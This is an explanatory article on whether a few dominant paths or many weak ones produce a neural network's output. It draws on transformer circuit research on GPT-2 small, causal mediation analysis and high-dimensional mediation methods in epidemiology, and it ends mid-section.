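# Do a few dominant paths or many weak ones produce a neural network's output?

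## What is a path through a network, and what would it mean for one to dominate?

A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through many simple parts arranged in layers. Most parts feed many later ones, so a word in the input can affect the output along many routes. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often explains a behaviour by naming a few of these routes. For example, one part might detect a repeated name, and another might use that result to produce the right word. Such an explanation is close to complete if a handful of routes carry nearly all of the effect on the output, but it covers only the most conspicuous part if thousands of faint routes carry most of it. Researchers have studied this question mainly in transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, and most closely in GPT-2 small,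 a model from 2019.

### The transformer as a graph

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as reading from and writing to a shared channel called the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, which starts as the token's vector. Every layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A final matrix then converts the stream into one raw score, or logit, for each token that could come next.

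Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers both add their outputs to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it compares a query vector with key vectors from that position and earlier ones to determine how much to attend to each, then copies a weighted mix of their value vectors. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are summed. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, passing the stream through a bank of neurons with a non-linear activation function. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

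Every component reads the sum of what came before it, so the model can be drawn as a graph. Under the usual rule, given by Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, an arrow runs from each component to every head and MLP in later layers, from each head also to the MLP in its own layer, and from everything to the output. This gives GPT-2 small 158 nodes, including the input and output, and 11,611 arrows if each head has a single input. A path is any chain of arrows from input to output. A circuit is a subset of the components and arrows that someone proposes to explain one behaviour.

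The number of paths through a network grows far faster than the number of arrows. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) counts the paths through attention. At each layer a path goes through one of H heads or skips the layer, so L layers give (H+1)^L paths, of which C(L,l)·H^l pass through exactly l heads. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which gives 13^12 paths at one token position, or about 2.3 × 10^13. One of these paths avoids every head, 144 use a single head, 9,504 use two, and nearly nine trillion use a head in all twelve layers. A path can also pass through or skip each layer's MLP, which doubles the options per layer to 26 and brings the total to 26^12 paths, about 9.5 × 10^16. Longer texts have more paths, because each head can draw on any earlier position.

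Many of these paths may carry very little. Dong and colleagues argue that attention networks with skip connections rely heavily on the short paths, much as earlier work found for residual networks in image recognition. The connections between heads also look sparse. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests 28,512 possible links between heads in GPT-2 and keeps 1,051 of them, or 3.7%. Each pair of heads in different layers has three possible links, one each for queries, keys and values. The remaining links can still combine into a very large number of paths, and the fact that a link exists does not show how much of a particular output passes through it.

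The figure of 26^12 counts routes in a graph. The output can't be split into 9.5 × 10^16 separate contributions, one per path, because the network's components are not linear. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The residual expansion*, proposed such a split, and its author conceded the error after Joseph Miller pointed out the nonlinearity in the comments. For example, suppose a component outputs nothing until its input exceeds 1 and then outputs the excess. Two paths that each deliver 0.6 to it produce 0 separately and 0.2 together, and the graph doesn't determine how to divide that 0.2 between them.

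The output becomes a sum over paths only once someone linearises the network. For models without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues do this by running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. Setting aside layer normalisation (a rescaling step), the logits are then a linear function of the tokens, and multiplying out the product of layers gives a sum with one term per path. This method doesn't work for MLPs because their activation functions remain nonlinear. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) instead move the input gradually from a baseline to its actual value, multiply the derivatives along a path at each step, and add up the products. The contributions of all paths then sum exactly to the difference between the network's outputs on the actual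 input and on the baseline, so each contribution is relative to the chosen baseline. Their experiments cover image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, not language models.

### Testing what a component does

Most evidence about language models comes from interventions. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input, and the experimenter checks how the answer changes. Activation patching uses a clean input, which is the prompt under study, and a corrupted input, which is a changed version that serves as the baseline. The experimenter runs the network on one of them and overwrites a chosen component's output with its value from the other. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the common terms "noising" for putting a corrupted value into a clean run and "denoising"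 for the reverse.

Researchers usually measure the result by the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. This cancels out anything that raises both scores equally, such as context that makes any name more likely to come next.

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), a small grammatical task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) devised for GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model's average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The right name had the higher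 logit 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly change the logits and then for heads that influence those heads. They identified 26 of the 144 heads and grouped them into seven roles.

| Role | Heads | What they do in the sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
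| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first, which also signals a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry that signal to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their score |
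| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over when the name movers are ablated |

The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the conference's website gives the number of heads as 28, but the full paper gives 26, and later work uses 26.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. But they left all the MLPs in place, and the model could not do the task once they removed every MLP after the first. The 87% therefore measures how much of the performance the circuit's heads preserve when the MLPs are intact.

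A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be missing parts. A version with 13 heads, without backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. The argument for the larger circuit is completeness, which requires a circuit to contain every part the network uses for the behaviour, including backups and parts that work against it. To meet this standard, the circuit and the full network should still agree when the same components are knocked out of both. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between faithfulness and completeness with an imaginary model that runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel and succeeds if either does. A circuit consisting of just one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because if that sub-circuit is knocked out, the model still works through the other one, which the circuit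 leaves out.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that GPT-2 small finds "Mary" through a particular circuit could mean that a few paths carry most of the effect (concentration), that a small subgraph is enough to reproduce the behaviour when everything else is ablated (sufficiency), or that only one such subgraph exists (uniqueness). Chen and colleagues call uniqueness the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis (roughly, that each function has its own privileged location in the network) and argue that much circuit research relies on it implicitly.

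The 87% faithfulness score is evidence that the circuit is sufficient, but only weak evidence that the effect is concentrated in a few paths, because a subgraph with few components can still contain a huge number of paths. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit lie in eleven of the twelve layers. If we count by the same rule as before, keeping the MLPs in place and ignoring which token position each head works at, these heads allow 241,920 sequences of heads and about 990 million paths. That is roughly one in 96 million of the paths in the whole model, but still far more than a few. The faithfulness score is the same whether one of these paths produces nearly all of the effect or the effect is spread over thousands.

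Concentration does not guarantee sufficiency either. If we freeze the attention patterns of GPT-2 small on the sample sentence, a route from "Mary" through a name mover to the output may well rank among the largest. But the name mover attends to "Mary" because S-inhibition heads steered it away from "John", and they act through the attention pattern, which is now frozen. The heads that selected the name can therefore be missing from a ranking that includes the route. If we keep only the top route and let the attention patterns vary again, the selection fails. A sufficient explanation also need not be unique. The imaginary model with two parallel sub-circuits has two sufficient explanations that share no component, and a search that stops at the first success will report only one of them.

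### The largest path and the largest share

"Dominant" is ambiguous. For example, suppose that only 81 paths in a linearised network affect some output, and that their total effect, the change in the output between the corrupted and the clean input, is 1.00. One path contributes 0.20, and the other eighty contribute 0.01 each.

The strongest path is twenty times as large as any other, so it would stand out on a bar chart, and a method that kept only paths above 0.05 would return it alone. Yet it supplies only a fifth of the total effect. The strongest path and thirty of the weak ones together account for half of the effect, and reaching 90% takes seventy of the weak ones along with the strongest. It is the most important path, but it would be mostly false to say that it is why the network gave this output. A ranking can show which path is largest, but calculating a path's share of the effect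 requires the total, including the paths too small to appear on the chart.

Elhage and colleagues faced this problem in practice with a two-layer model without MLPs. No single path through two successive heads looked important, but they noted that such paths might still "matter in aggregate", so they removed all of them together and measured the loss. The joint effect was also small, though they expected it might be larger in bigger models.

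Because paths can also make negative contributions, a path's percentage means little unless its author says which total it is a percentage of. If we add two paths to the invented network, contributing +0.50 and −0.50, the net contribution of all the paths (their sum with signs kept) is still 1.00, but the gross contribution (the sum of their sizes regardless of sign) rises from 1.00 to 2.00. The new positive path now makes the largest positive contribution, which is half of the net total but a quarter of the gross. If the pair instead contributed +1.50 and −1.50, the positive path would supply 150% of the net total, even though deleting both paths together would leave that total unchanged.

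Liu and colleagues found cancellation on this scale in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. One neuron was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". Its 16,384 onward paths were individually far from weak, but their positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled, so measuring only the neuron's overall contribution would have given a value close to zero. The positive and negative totals were similar in size to those for digits where the neuron had a large net effect.

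In the IOI circuit, the negative name movers work against the name movers. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge and so avoid heavy penalties when it is wrong. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues denoised heads one at a time, the strongest name mover raised the logit difference by about 2.6, while the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.8 and 1.6. The absolute sizes of these effects total 5.0 and their net is about 0.2, but effects don't simply add in a real network. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.7, while ablating only the 26 in the circuit lowered it by 4.8.

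## How does causal mediation analysis define the effect of one route?

Causal mediation analysis is a set of statistical methods for dividing the effect of a cause into the parts that pass through different intermediate variables, called mediators. Epidemiologists and social scientists use it to study how a treatment works, for example to estimate how much of a drug's effect comes from a change in blood pressure. Interpretability researchers apply the same definitions to neural networks. The input is the treatment, a component is the mediator, and a score such as the logit difference is the outcome.

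### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. Let A be the treatment, where a means taking the drug and a′ means not taking it. Let M be the amount of aspirin and Y be recovery. Then M(a) is the amount of aspirin a patient would take if they took the drug, Y(a) is what their recovery would be if they took the drug, and Y(a, m) is what their recovery would be if they took the drug and someone set their aspirin to the amount m.

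The notation can be nested. Y(a, M(a′)) is the recovery of a patient who takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Y(a, M(a)) equals Y(a), because setting the aspirin to the amount the patient would have taken anyway changes nothing.

The total effect is TE = Y(a) − Y(a′). The simplest direct effect is the controlled direct effect, Y(a, m) − Y(a′, m), which compares the two treatments while holding aspirin fixed. Its value can depend on the amount of aspirin. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The controlled direct effect for this patient is zero without aspirin and positive with it.

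No controlled indirect effect exists. Holding aspirin constant closes the route through aspirin and leaves the direct route open, but there is no variable to hold constant that would close the direct route. Nested values get around this. We can ask what would happen if the patient stayed off the drug but took the aspirin they would have taken on it. This gives three more definitions, here for one patient, though studies usually report averages:

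- The pure direct effect is PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′).
- The pure indirect effect is PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).
- The natural indirect effect is NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).

The PIE measures the effect of moving only the mediator to its treated value. The NIE measures what is lost when only the mediator moves back to its baseline value. Pearl's patient benefits only when taking both the drug and aspirin, so the PIE is zero and the NIE is the whole benefit.

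The names of these effects often cause confusion. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect in 1992, and Pearl later kept their definition of the direct effect but renamed it "natural" instead of "pure". Pearl's natural indirect effect keeps the treatment at baseline, so it is the PIE in the list above. Vansteelandt and Daniel instead keep the treatment at *a*, as do Vaidyanathan and colleagues for neural networks. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2015) avoids the confusion by using both Robins and Greenland's word and Pearl's in each name.

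| Quantity | Formula | Other names for it |
|---|---|---|
| PDE | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | Natural direct effect, pure natural direct effect |
| PIE | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | Natural indirect effect, pure natural indirect effect |
| NIE | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | Total indirect effect, total natural indirect effect |

The total effect always equals PDE + NIE, because the term Y(a, M(a′)) cancels in the sum, but it does not generally equal PDE + PIE. Pearl equivalently writes the total effect as the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from a back to a′. The NIE in the table is that reverse effect with its sign flipped.

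### Adding up paths in a linear system

With two mediators, we can distinguish the effect of a component from the effect of a path. Suppose that M1 feeds M2 and that every relationship is linear:

- M1 = 0.5A
- M2 = 0.3A + 0.4M1
- Y = 0.1A + 0.8M1 + 0.5M2

Let A be 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives its effect.

| Path | Calculation | Effect |
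|---|---|---|
| A → Y | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| A → M1 → Y | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 |
| A → M2 → Y | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 |
| A → M1 → M2 → Y | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 0.75 |

The effect of each component is the sum of the two paths through it, which is 0.50 for M1 and 0.25 for M2. Adding the direct effect of 0.10 gives 0.85, which is more than the total effect of 0.75 because the path through both components is counted twice. As percentages of the total effect, M1 gets 67%, M2 gets 33% and the direct path gets 13%, which add up to 113%. Setting both components to their corrupted values at once lowers the output by 0.65, which is less than the 0.75 we get by adding their separate effects.

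This error grows with depth. In a linear network, adding up all the component effects counts a path once for each component on it, so a path through one head in each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers would be counted twelve times. Component effects can still show which parts matter, but they are shares of the total effect only if no path goes through more than one of the components.

Multiplying coefficients only works for linear systems, so a path's effect needs a more general definition. Pearl proposed one, and *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) developed it. The analyst chooses the arrows whose effect is to be measured and recomputes the system so that each variable receives clean values along those arrows and corrupted values along all others. The path-specific effect is the resulting output minus the corrupted output.

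For the path A → M1 → M2 → Y, M1 takes its clean value of 0.5. M2 receives this value from M1 but still receives 0 from A, so it becomes 0.2. Y receives 0.2 from M2 and corrupted values from everything else, so it becomes 0.1. In the notation above, the effect is Y(a′, M1(a′), M2(a′, M1(a))) − Y(a′). This effect matches the product of the coefficients, but the same procedure works if the three equations are nonlinear.

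### When the effect depends on everything else

In the linear example, it makes no difference whether M1 changes while the rest of the system is clean or while it is corrupted. Its NIE and PIE are both 0.50. In a nonlinear system they can differ, and the difference is the interaction effect:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the sum of the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the mediated interaction (INT). Since the total effect (TE) is the pure direct effect (PDE) plus the NIE, TE = PDE + PIE + INT. VanderWeele (2013) showed in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* that what researchers often take for an indirect effect includes both PIE and INT. A positive INT means that the component has a larger effect when the rest of the system is in its clean state, and a negative INT means that it has a smaller one.

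Two logic gates show how much the measures can differ. Suppose a component M and the rest of the network, B, are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of M and B is 1, while an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are.

| | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean output, Y(a) | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted output, Y(a′) | 0 | 0 |
| M corrupted, B clean, Y(a, M(a′)) | 1 | 0 |
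| M clean, B corrupted, Y(a′, M(a)) | 1 | 0 |
| NIE of M | 0 | 1 |
| PIE of M | 1 | 0 |
| INT | −1 | +1 |

With the OR gate, corrupting M doesn't change the output because B still produces it. Someone who measured only the NIE would conclude that M is irrelevant, even though M can produce the output alone. With the AND gate, someone who measured only the PIE would also conclude that M is irrelevant, even though the output requires it. Both gates are symmetric in M and B, so B has the same effects as M. The two NIEs therefore sum to 0 for the OR gate and 2 for the AND gate, while the two PIEs sum to 2 for the OR gate and 0 for the AND gate. The total effect is 1 in every case.

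Pearl's example, in which a patient needs both the drug and the aspirin, is an AND gate. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a similar example from a book by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two attack a disease together. The paper describes the direct and indirect effects as both zero, although the drug works. That is correct if "indirect effect" means the PIE, but the NIE is the drug's entire effect.

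Most interactions are less extreme. In the earlier example, two paths produce 0.2 only by pushing a component past its threshold together. Each path has an NIE of 0.2, because removing either one removes the whole output. Each has a PIE of 0, because neither produces any output alone, so neither measure divides the 0.2 between the paths.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula for the interaction, INT, when the function after the component is smooth. INT equals the change in the component's output, times the average curvature of that function, times the change in everything that bypasses the component. For example, let Y = (M + B)², where M and B are both 0 when corrupted, and M is 1 and B is 2 when clean. The output is 9 when both are clean, 4 when only M is corrupted, 1 when only M is clean, and 0 when both are corrupted. The NIE is therefore 9 − 4 = 5, the PIE is 1 − 0 = 1, and INT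 is 5 − 1 = 4. The formula also gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, since M changes by 1, the second derivative of a square is 2, and B changes by 2. INT is zero if either change is zero or the function has no curvature over the relevant range.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the PIE as the effect that passes exclusively through the component, and the interaction as something extra that the NIE includes. Daniel and colleagues instead describe the choice between the PIE and the NIE as somewhat arbitrary in many contexts, since it only determines whether the interaction counts as part of the indirect effect or the direct one. The OR gate supports the second view, because M and B each have a PIE equal to the total effect, and these can't both be exclusive shares of it.

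### Why one path can have several effects

The same ambiguity affects individual paths, and it can change which one looks dominant. If we add an interaction to the linear example, so that Y = 0.1A + 0.8M1 + 0.5M2 + 2 × M1 × M2, the total effect rises from 0.75 to 1.25. The table shows each path's effect when the others are all corrupted, when they are all clean, and when we switch the paths from corrupted to clean one at a time in two orders.

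| Path | All others corrupted | A → M1 → Y switched first | A → M1 → Y switched last | All others clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → Y | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A → M1 → Y | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A → M2 → Y | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| A → M1 → M2 → Y | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Sum | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

A → M1 → Y accounts for 72% of the total effect and looks dominant when it goes last, but it accounts for 32% and ranks below A → M2 → Y when it goes first. The system is the same in both cases, and the path effects add up exactly to the total effect in either order.

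Daniel and colleagues count the ways to split the total effect among the four paths through two mediators in sequence. Each path's effect has eight versions, because each of the other three paths can be clean or corrupted. There are 8⁴ = 4,096 ways to choose one version for each path, but only 24 are guaranteed to sum to the total effect, one for each of the 4! orders in which we can switch the paths from corrupted to clean. With n mediators in sequence, there are 2ⁿ paths and (2ⁿ)! valid decompositions, so three mediators give 40,320.

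Measuring each path's effect with the other paths at baseline is simple, but the results may not add up to the total effect. Daniel and colleagues point out that Albert and Nelson had earlier reported each path's effect as a proportion of the sum of these effects. In the example above, A → M1 → Y would have a share of 0.40 out of 0.75, or 53%, even though the total effect is 1.25.

One alternative is to average over all 24 orders, which splits each interaction evenly between the paths involved. The averages are 0.65 for A → M1 → Y, 0.30 for A → M2 → Y, 0.20 for the path through both mediators and 0.10 for the direct path, which sum to 1.25. But Daniel and colleagues say they know of no intuitive interpretation of these averages with two or more mediators, and they recommend reporting how much the individual versions vary as well.

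The versions of a path's effect sometimes barely differ. Daniel and colleagues studied heavy drinking and blood pressure in 1,275 men from Izhevsk in Russia, with body mass index and a liver enzyme, GGT, as mediators. Heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by an estimated 7.63 mmHg. The eight versions of the effect through GGT alone ranged only from 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg, and those of the direct effect from 5.07 to 5.25. The interactions were weak, so all 24 decompositions gave nearly the same results. Claims about the relative strength of paths can therefore be sound in a nonlinear system, but researchers have to check that they hold across the versions.

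### The recanting witness

A path's effect may be impossible to measure even when it is defined. Statisticians call an effect identifiable if the available data, together with assumptions about what causes what, determine its value. Pearl found that the effect along a path like A → M1 → M2 → Y is not identifiable even without hidden common causes, but he did not establish which path-specific effects are. Avin and colleagues did so four years later.

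Their example is AZT, a drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Suppose we want the effect of AZT on survival with antibiotic use held at what it would have been without AZT. We then want to include pneumonia's direct effect on survival but exclude its effect through antibiotics. Pneumonia must therefore take its value under AZT along the direct path and its value without AZT along the path through antibiotics.

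Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, like a witness who changes their story. It is a variable other than the treatment that lies on a path we want to measure and also affects the outcome along a path we want to exclude. They prove that if there is one, even data from every possible experiment cannot, in general, identify the path-specific effect. Experiments can identify the effect if there are no recanting witnesses and no hidden common causes. Excluding painkillers instead of antibiotics causes no problem, because in this example headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

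Part of their proof uses two imaginary populations in which two-thirds of people have a condition without treatment and one-third have it with treatment. In the first population, a third of the people gain the condition from treatment and the rest lose it. In the second, a third always have it, a third lose it, and a third never have it. Every experiment gives the same results for both populations, since each person is either treated or not. But suppose one path carries the condition as it would be without treatment, the other carries it as it would be with treatment, and the outcome occurs if the condition is present along either path or a coin lands heads. Then the outcome occurs for everyone in the first population and for five-sixths of the people in the second.

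Daniel and colleagues found that, without further assumptions, the data could identify only eight of the 32 path-specific effects for two mediators. The other 24 depend on how strongly a person's M1 under treatment correlates with their M1 without it, and data on people contain no information about that correlation. When they varied the shared part of the variation in M1 from 0 to 1, the Izhevsk results hardly changed. Other quantities avoid the problem, such as the interventional effects of Vansteelandt and Daniel, which use the mediator's distribution in a population instead of each person's own value. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) also avoids combining different conditions for the same person, so that future randomised trials could test its claims. It proves that its results stay closely tied to the older ones except when there is a recanting witness.

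A neural network doesn't have this problem, because we can run it on both inputs and record every value, so we know both M1(a) and M1(a′) exactly for the same network. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a component's effect can be computed exactly for a fixed input and a fixed corruption. The effect may differ for other inputs.

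In a transformer, the residual stream just before any component is a recanting witness, because it feeds into the component and also continues past it to later layers. For an attention head, the stream also reaches the other heads in the same layer. If we corrupt only that head's input, its output reflects the corrupted stream while everything that bypasses it reflects the clean one. Later layers then process a combination that may not arise from either input alone.

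Vaidyanathan and colleagues take this as a reason to suspect that the NIE doesn't isolate a component's own contribution. But a recanting witness is not the same as an interaction. In the linear example, M1 is a recanting witness for the path through both mediators, yet its interaction effect is zero, and Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception to their result. The AND gate has an interaction but no recanting witness if M and B each depend only on the input. Effects in a transformer are hard to interpret because the model processes the component's output nonlinearly together with everything that bypasses the component.

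### Noising and denoising

Activation patching computes these effects directly. For the IOI task, a might be the sentence about Mary and John, and a′ a similar sentence with three unrelated names. Running the model on each gives the logit differences Y(a) and Y(a′). Noising a head puts its corrupted output into the clean run, which gives Y(a, M(a′)). Denoising puts its clean output into the corrupted run, which gives Y(a′, M(a)). The drop in the logit difference from noising is the NIE, and the rise from denoising is the PIE. The same four numbers also give the PDE and INT. Measuring all 144 heads of GPT-2 small this way takes two ordinary runs and 288 patched ones for each pair of inputs. Researchers usually report averages over many pairs.

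Jesse Vig and colleagues brought this kind of analysis to language models in a 2020 study of gender bias. They found that the NIE and PIE of attention heads were nearly equal, and assumed no interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the near-equality to the small difference between the inputs, a single pronoun changed from "she" to "he". The assumption does not hold in general. For the strongest name mover in the IOI circuit, denoising gives an effect of about 2.6 and noising only 0.3.

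The terms "importance" and "indirect effect" mean little unless a paper specifies which runs it compared. Méloux and colleagues subtract the clean result from the noised one, so a helpful component gets a negative score. They say that ACDC and EAP-IG, two automated methods for finding circuits, commonly measure the effect of restoring clean values, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite the papers that introduced these methods as examples of noising. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" also turns noising into denoising, with the sign reversed.

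A component's PIE is the path-specific effect, as Avin and colleagues define it, of all the paths through that component together. Path patching can isolate a single path by intervening only on chosen arrows, but the experimenter must also decide whether everything off the path takes its corrupted or clean value. With the interaction in the example above, that decision alone changes the effect of A → M1 → Y from 0.40 to 0.90.

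## How does mediation analysis handle many weak routes?

Geneticists and epidemiologists often study far more candidate mediators than they have people in their sample. For example, a person's education might affect their blood sugar through DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA that help regulate genes. Researchers can measure these marks at hundreds of thousands of sites, and the effect through each site may be too small to detect even if the sites together account for most of education's effect. Statisticians call the methods for such data high-dimensional mediation analysis.

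Clark-Boucher, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for mediation analysis with high-dimensional DNA methylation data*, describe twelve of these methods. Most start from two linear models, one for each mediator and one for the outcome:

- M_j = α_j A + error
- Y = γA + β_1 M_1 + … + β_p M_p + error

Mediator j contributes α_j β_j. These contributions sum to the joint indirect effect, and adding the direct effect γ gives the total effect.

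### A hundred small effects

Suppose an exposure acts through 100 mediators, each with a true indirect effect of 0.01. Researchers estimate each effect with a standard error of 0.01, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. To limit false positives, they apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level of 0.05 by the number of tests to give 0.0005. An estimate must then lie at least 3.48 standard errors from zero to be significant. Each mediator has about a 0.66% chance of meeting this threshold, so a study would detect 0.66 mediators on average, and 52% of such studies would detect none.

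The sum is easy to detect. The true effects add up to 1.0, and because the variances of independent errors add, the standard error of the sum is √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. The estimated sum is typically about ten standard errors from zero. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise to 0.33.

Any mediator that passes with a positive estimate must have an estimate of at least 0.0348, which is 3.5 times the true effect. On average, these estimates are 3.8 times the true effect, but each is still only about 4% of the joint effect. Without the correction, about 17 mediators would pass at the 0.05 level, and their estimates would average 2.5 times the true effect and sum to about 0.42. Estimating the selected effects again on fresh data removes the overestimation, but it doesn't recover the mediators that failed the test.

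### Naming mediators or measuring their sum

Researchers who test one mediator at a time fit a separate pair of models for each, and usually require both links, from exposure to mediator and from mediator to outcome, to be significant. This is strict when most candidates have neither link, because both p-values then fall below 0.05 by chance only once in 400 tests. *Benchmarking high-dimensional mediation methods in epigenome-wide studies* (Lin, 2026) describes newer tests that correct for this. Separate models also leave out the other mediators, so a mediator with no effect can look important because it correlates with one that has an effect. This approach therefore produces a list of candidates but doesn't estimate how much of the exposure's effect they carry together.

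Researchers often discard most candidates before using penalised selection, which puts the rest into one outcome model and penalises non-zero coefficients, setting many of them to exactly zero. *Identifying Damage Pathways Linking Sequence Composition to Storage Failure* (Li, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studies why data stored in DNA becomes unreadable. It ranks 320 types of damage by the size of α_j β_j, keeps at most n/log n of them for n observations, and ends up with 14. These steps give a short list with estimated contributions, but the ranking, the penalty or the final significance test can remove a weak route.

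Bayesian shrinkage can keep the weak routes. The Bayesian sparse linear mixed model (BSLMM) assumes that most coefficients come from a narrow normal distribution around zero and a minority from a wider one. It shrinks small effects without setting them to zero, so they still count towards the total. It also estimates each mediator's probability of belonging to the wider group, but that group is hard to identify when every mediator has some effect. Clark-Boucher and colleagues simulated 2,000 candidate mediators, 20 of them active, and with 2,500 people BSLMM detected 45% of the active ones. In a harder simulation with 1,000 people, weaker mediation and a small effect for every candidate, the best method detected only 9% of the larger effects, and BSLMM did worst.

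Researchers can also treat all the mediators as one block and estimate only their joint indirect effect, for example by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect. This doesn't require knowing which mediators affect which others, but the estimate doesn't show which mediators matter. If a study has more mediators than people, researchers need further assumptions or a way to combine mediators before fitting the model.

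### Education and blood sugar

Clark-Boucher and colleagues compared these approaches on data from 963 participants in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, an American study of heart disease. The exposure was having less than a four-year college degree, and the outcome was HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months. They kept the 2,000 methylation sites most strongly associated with education, out of 402,339 measured, and several methods used only 141 of those. The effects below are in standard deviations of HbA1c.

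| Method | Approach | Sites selected | Joint indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | One at a time | 0 | Not estimated |
| HIMA | Penalised selection | 3 | 0.03 |
| MedFix | Penalised selection | 3 | 0.07 |
| HDMA | Penalised selection | 11 | 0.13 |
| Pathway LASSO | Penalised selection | 141 | 0.13 |
| BSLMM | Bayesian shrinkage | 3 | 0.14 |
| PCMA | Block | None named | 0.15 |
| SPCMA | Block, in groups | Three groups of 762 to 797 | 0.17 |
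| HILMA | Block | None named | 0.03 |
| PMED | Block, by subtraction | Not reported | 0.00 |

Testing one site at a time found nothing, while five methods estimated a joint effect between 0.13 and 0.17. Most estimates of the total effect were between 0.17 and 0.20, so methylation would account for most of it by these figures. But the other four methods estimated a joint effect between 0.00 and 0.07, and the comparison gives no confidence intervals. Clark-Boucher and colleagues also caution against interpreting the results causally, because methylation and blood sugar were measured at the same time.

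HDMA and BSLMM give similar estimates of the joint effect, 0.13 and 0.14, but distribute it very differently across sites. HDMA's 11 sites account for its entire estimate. In BSLMM, the same 11 sites contribute about 0.0125, less than a tenth of the total, and the rest is spread over other sites. Each result reflects the method's assumptions, since HDMA is designed to find a few active sites and BSLMM gives every site a small effect. The similar totals therefore don't show whether the effect comes from a few sites or many.

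The choice of method changes the list of mediators in larger samples too. Lin applied four methods to 2,366 people in the Taiwan Biobank to study how body mass index affects fasting glucose through methylation. The methods selected one, two, three and seven sites, and only one site was common to all four. The estimated effect through that site ranged from 0.067 to 0.130 mg/dL per unit of body mass index.

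### When positive and negative routes cancel

If fifty of the hundred mediators had effects of +0.01 and the other fifty had effects of −0.01, the joint indirect effect would be zero, and a block estimate would suggest no mediation.

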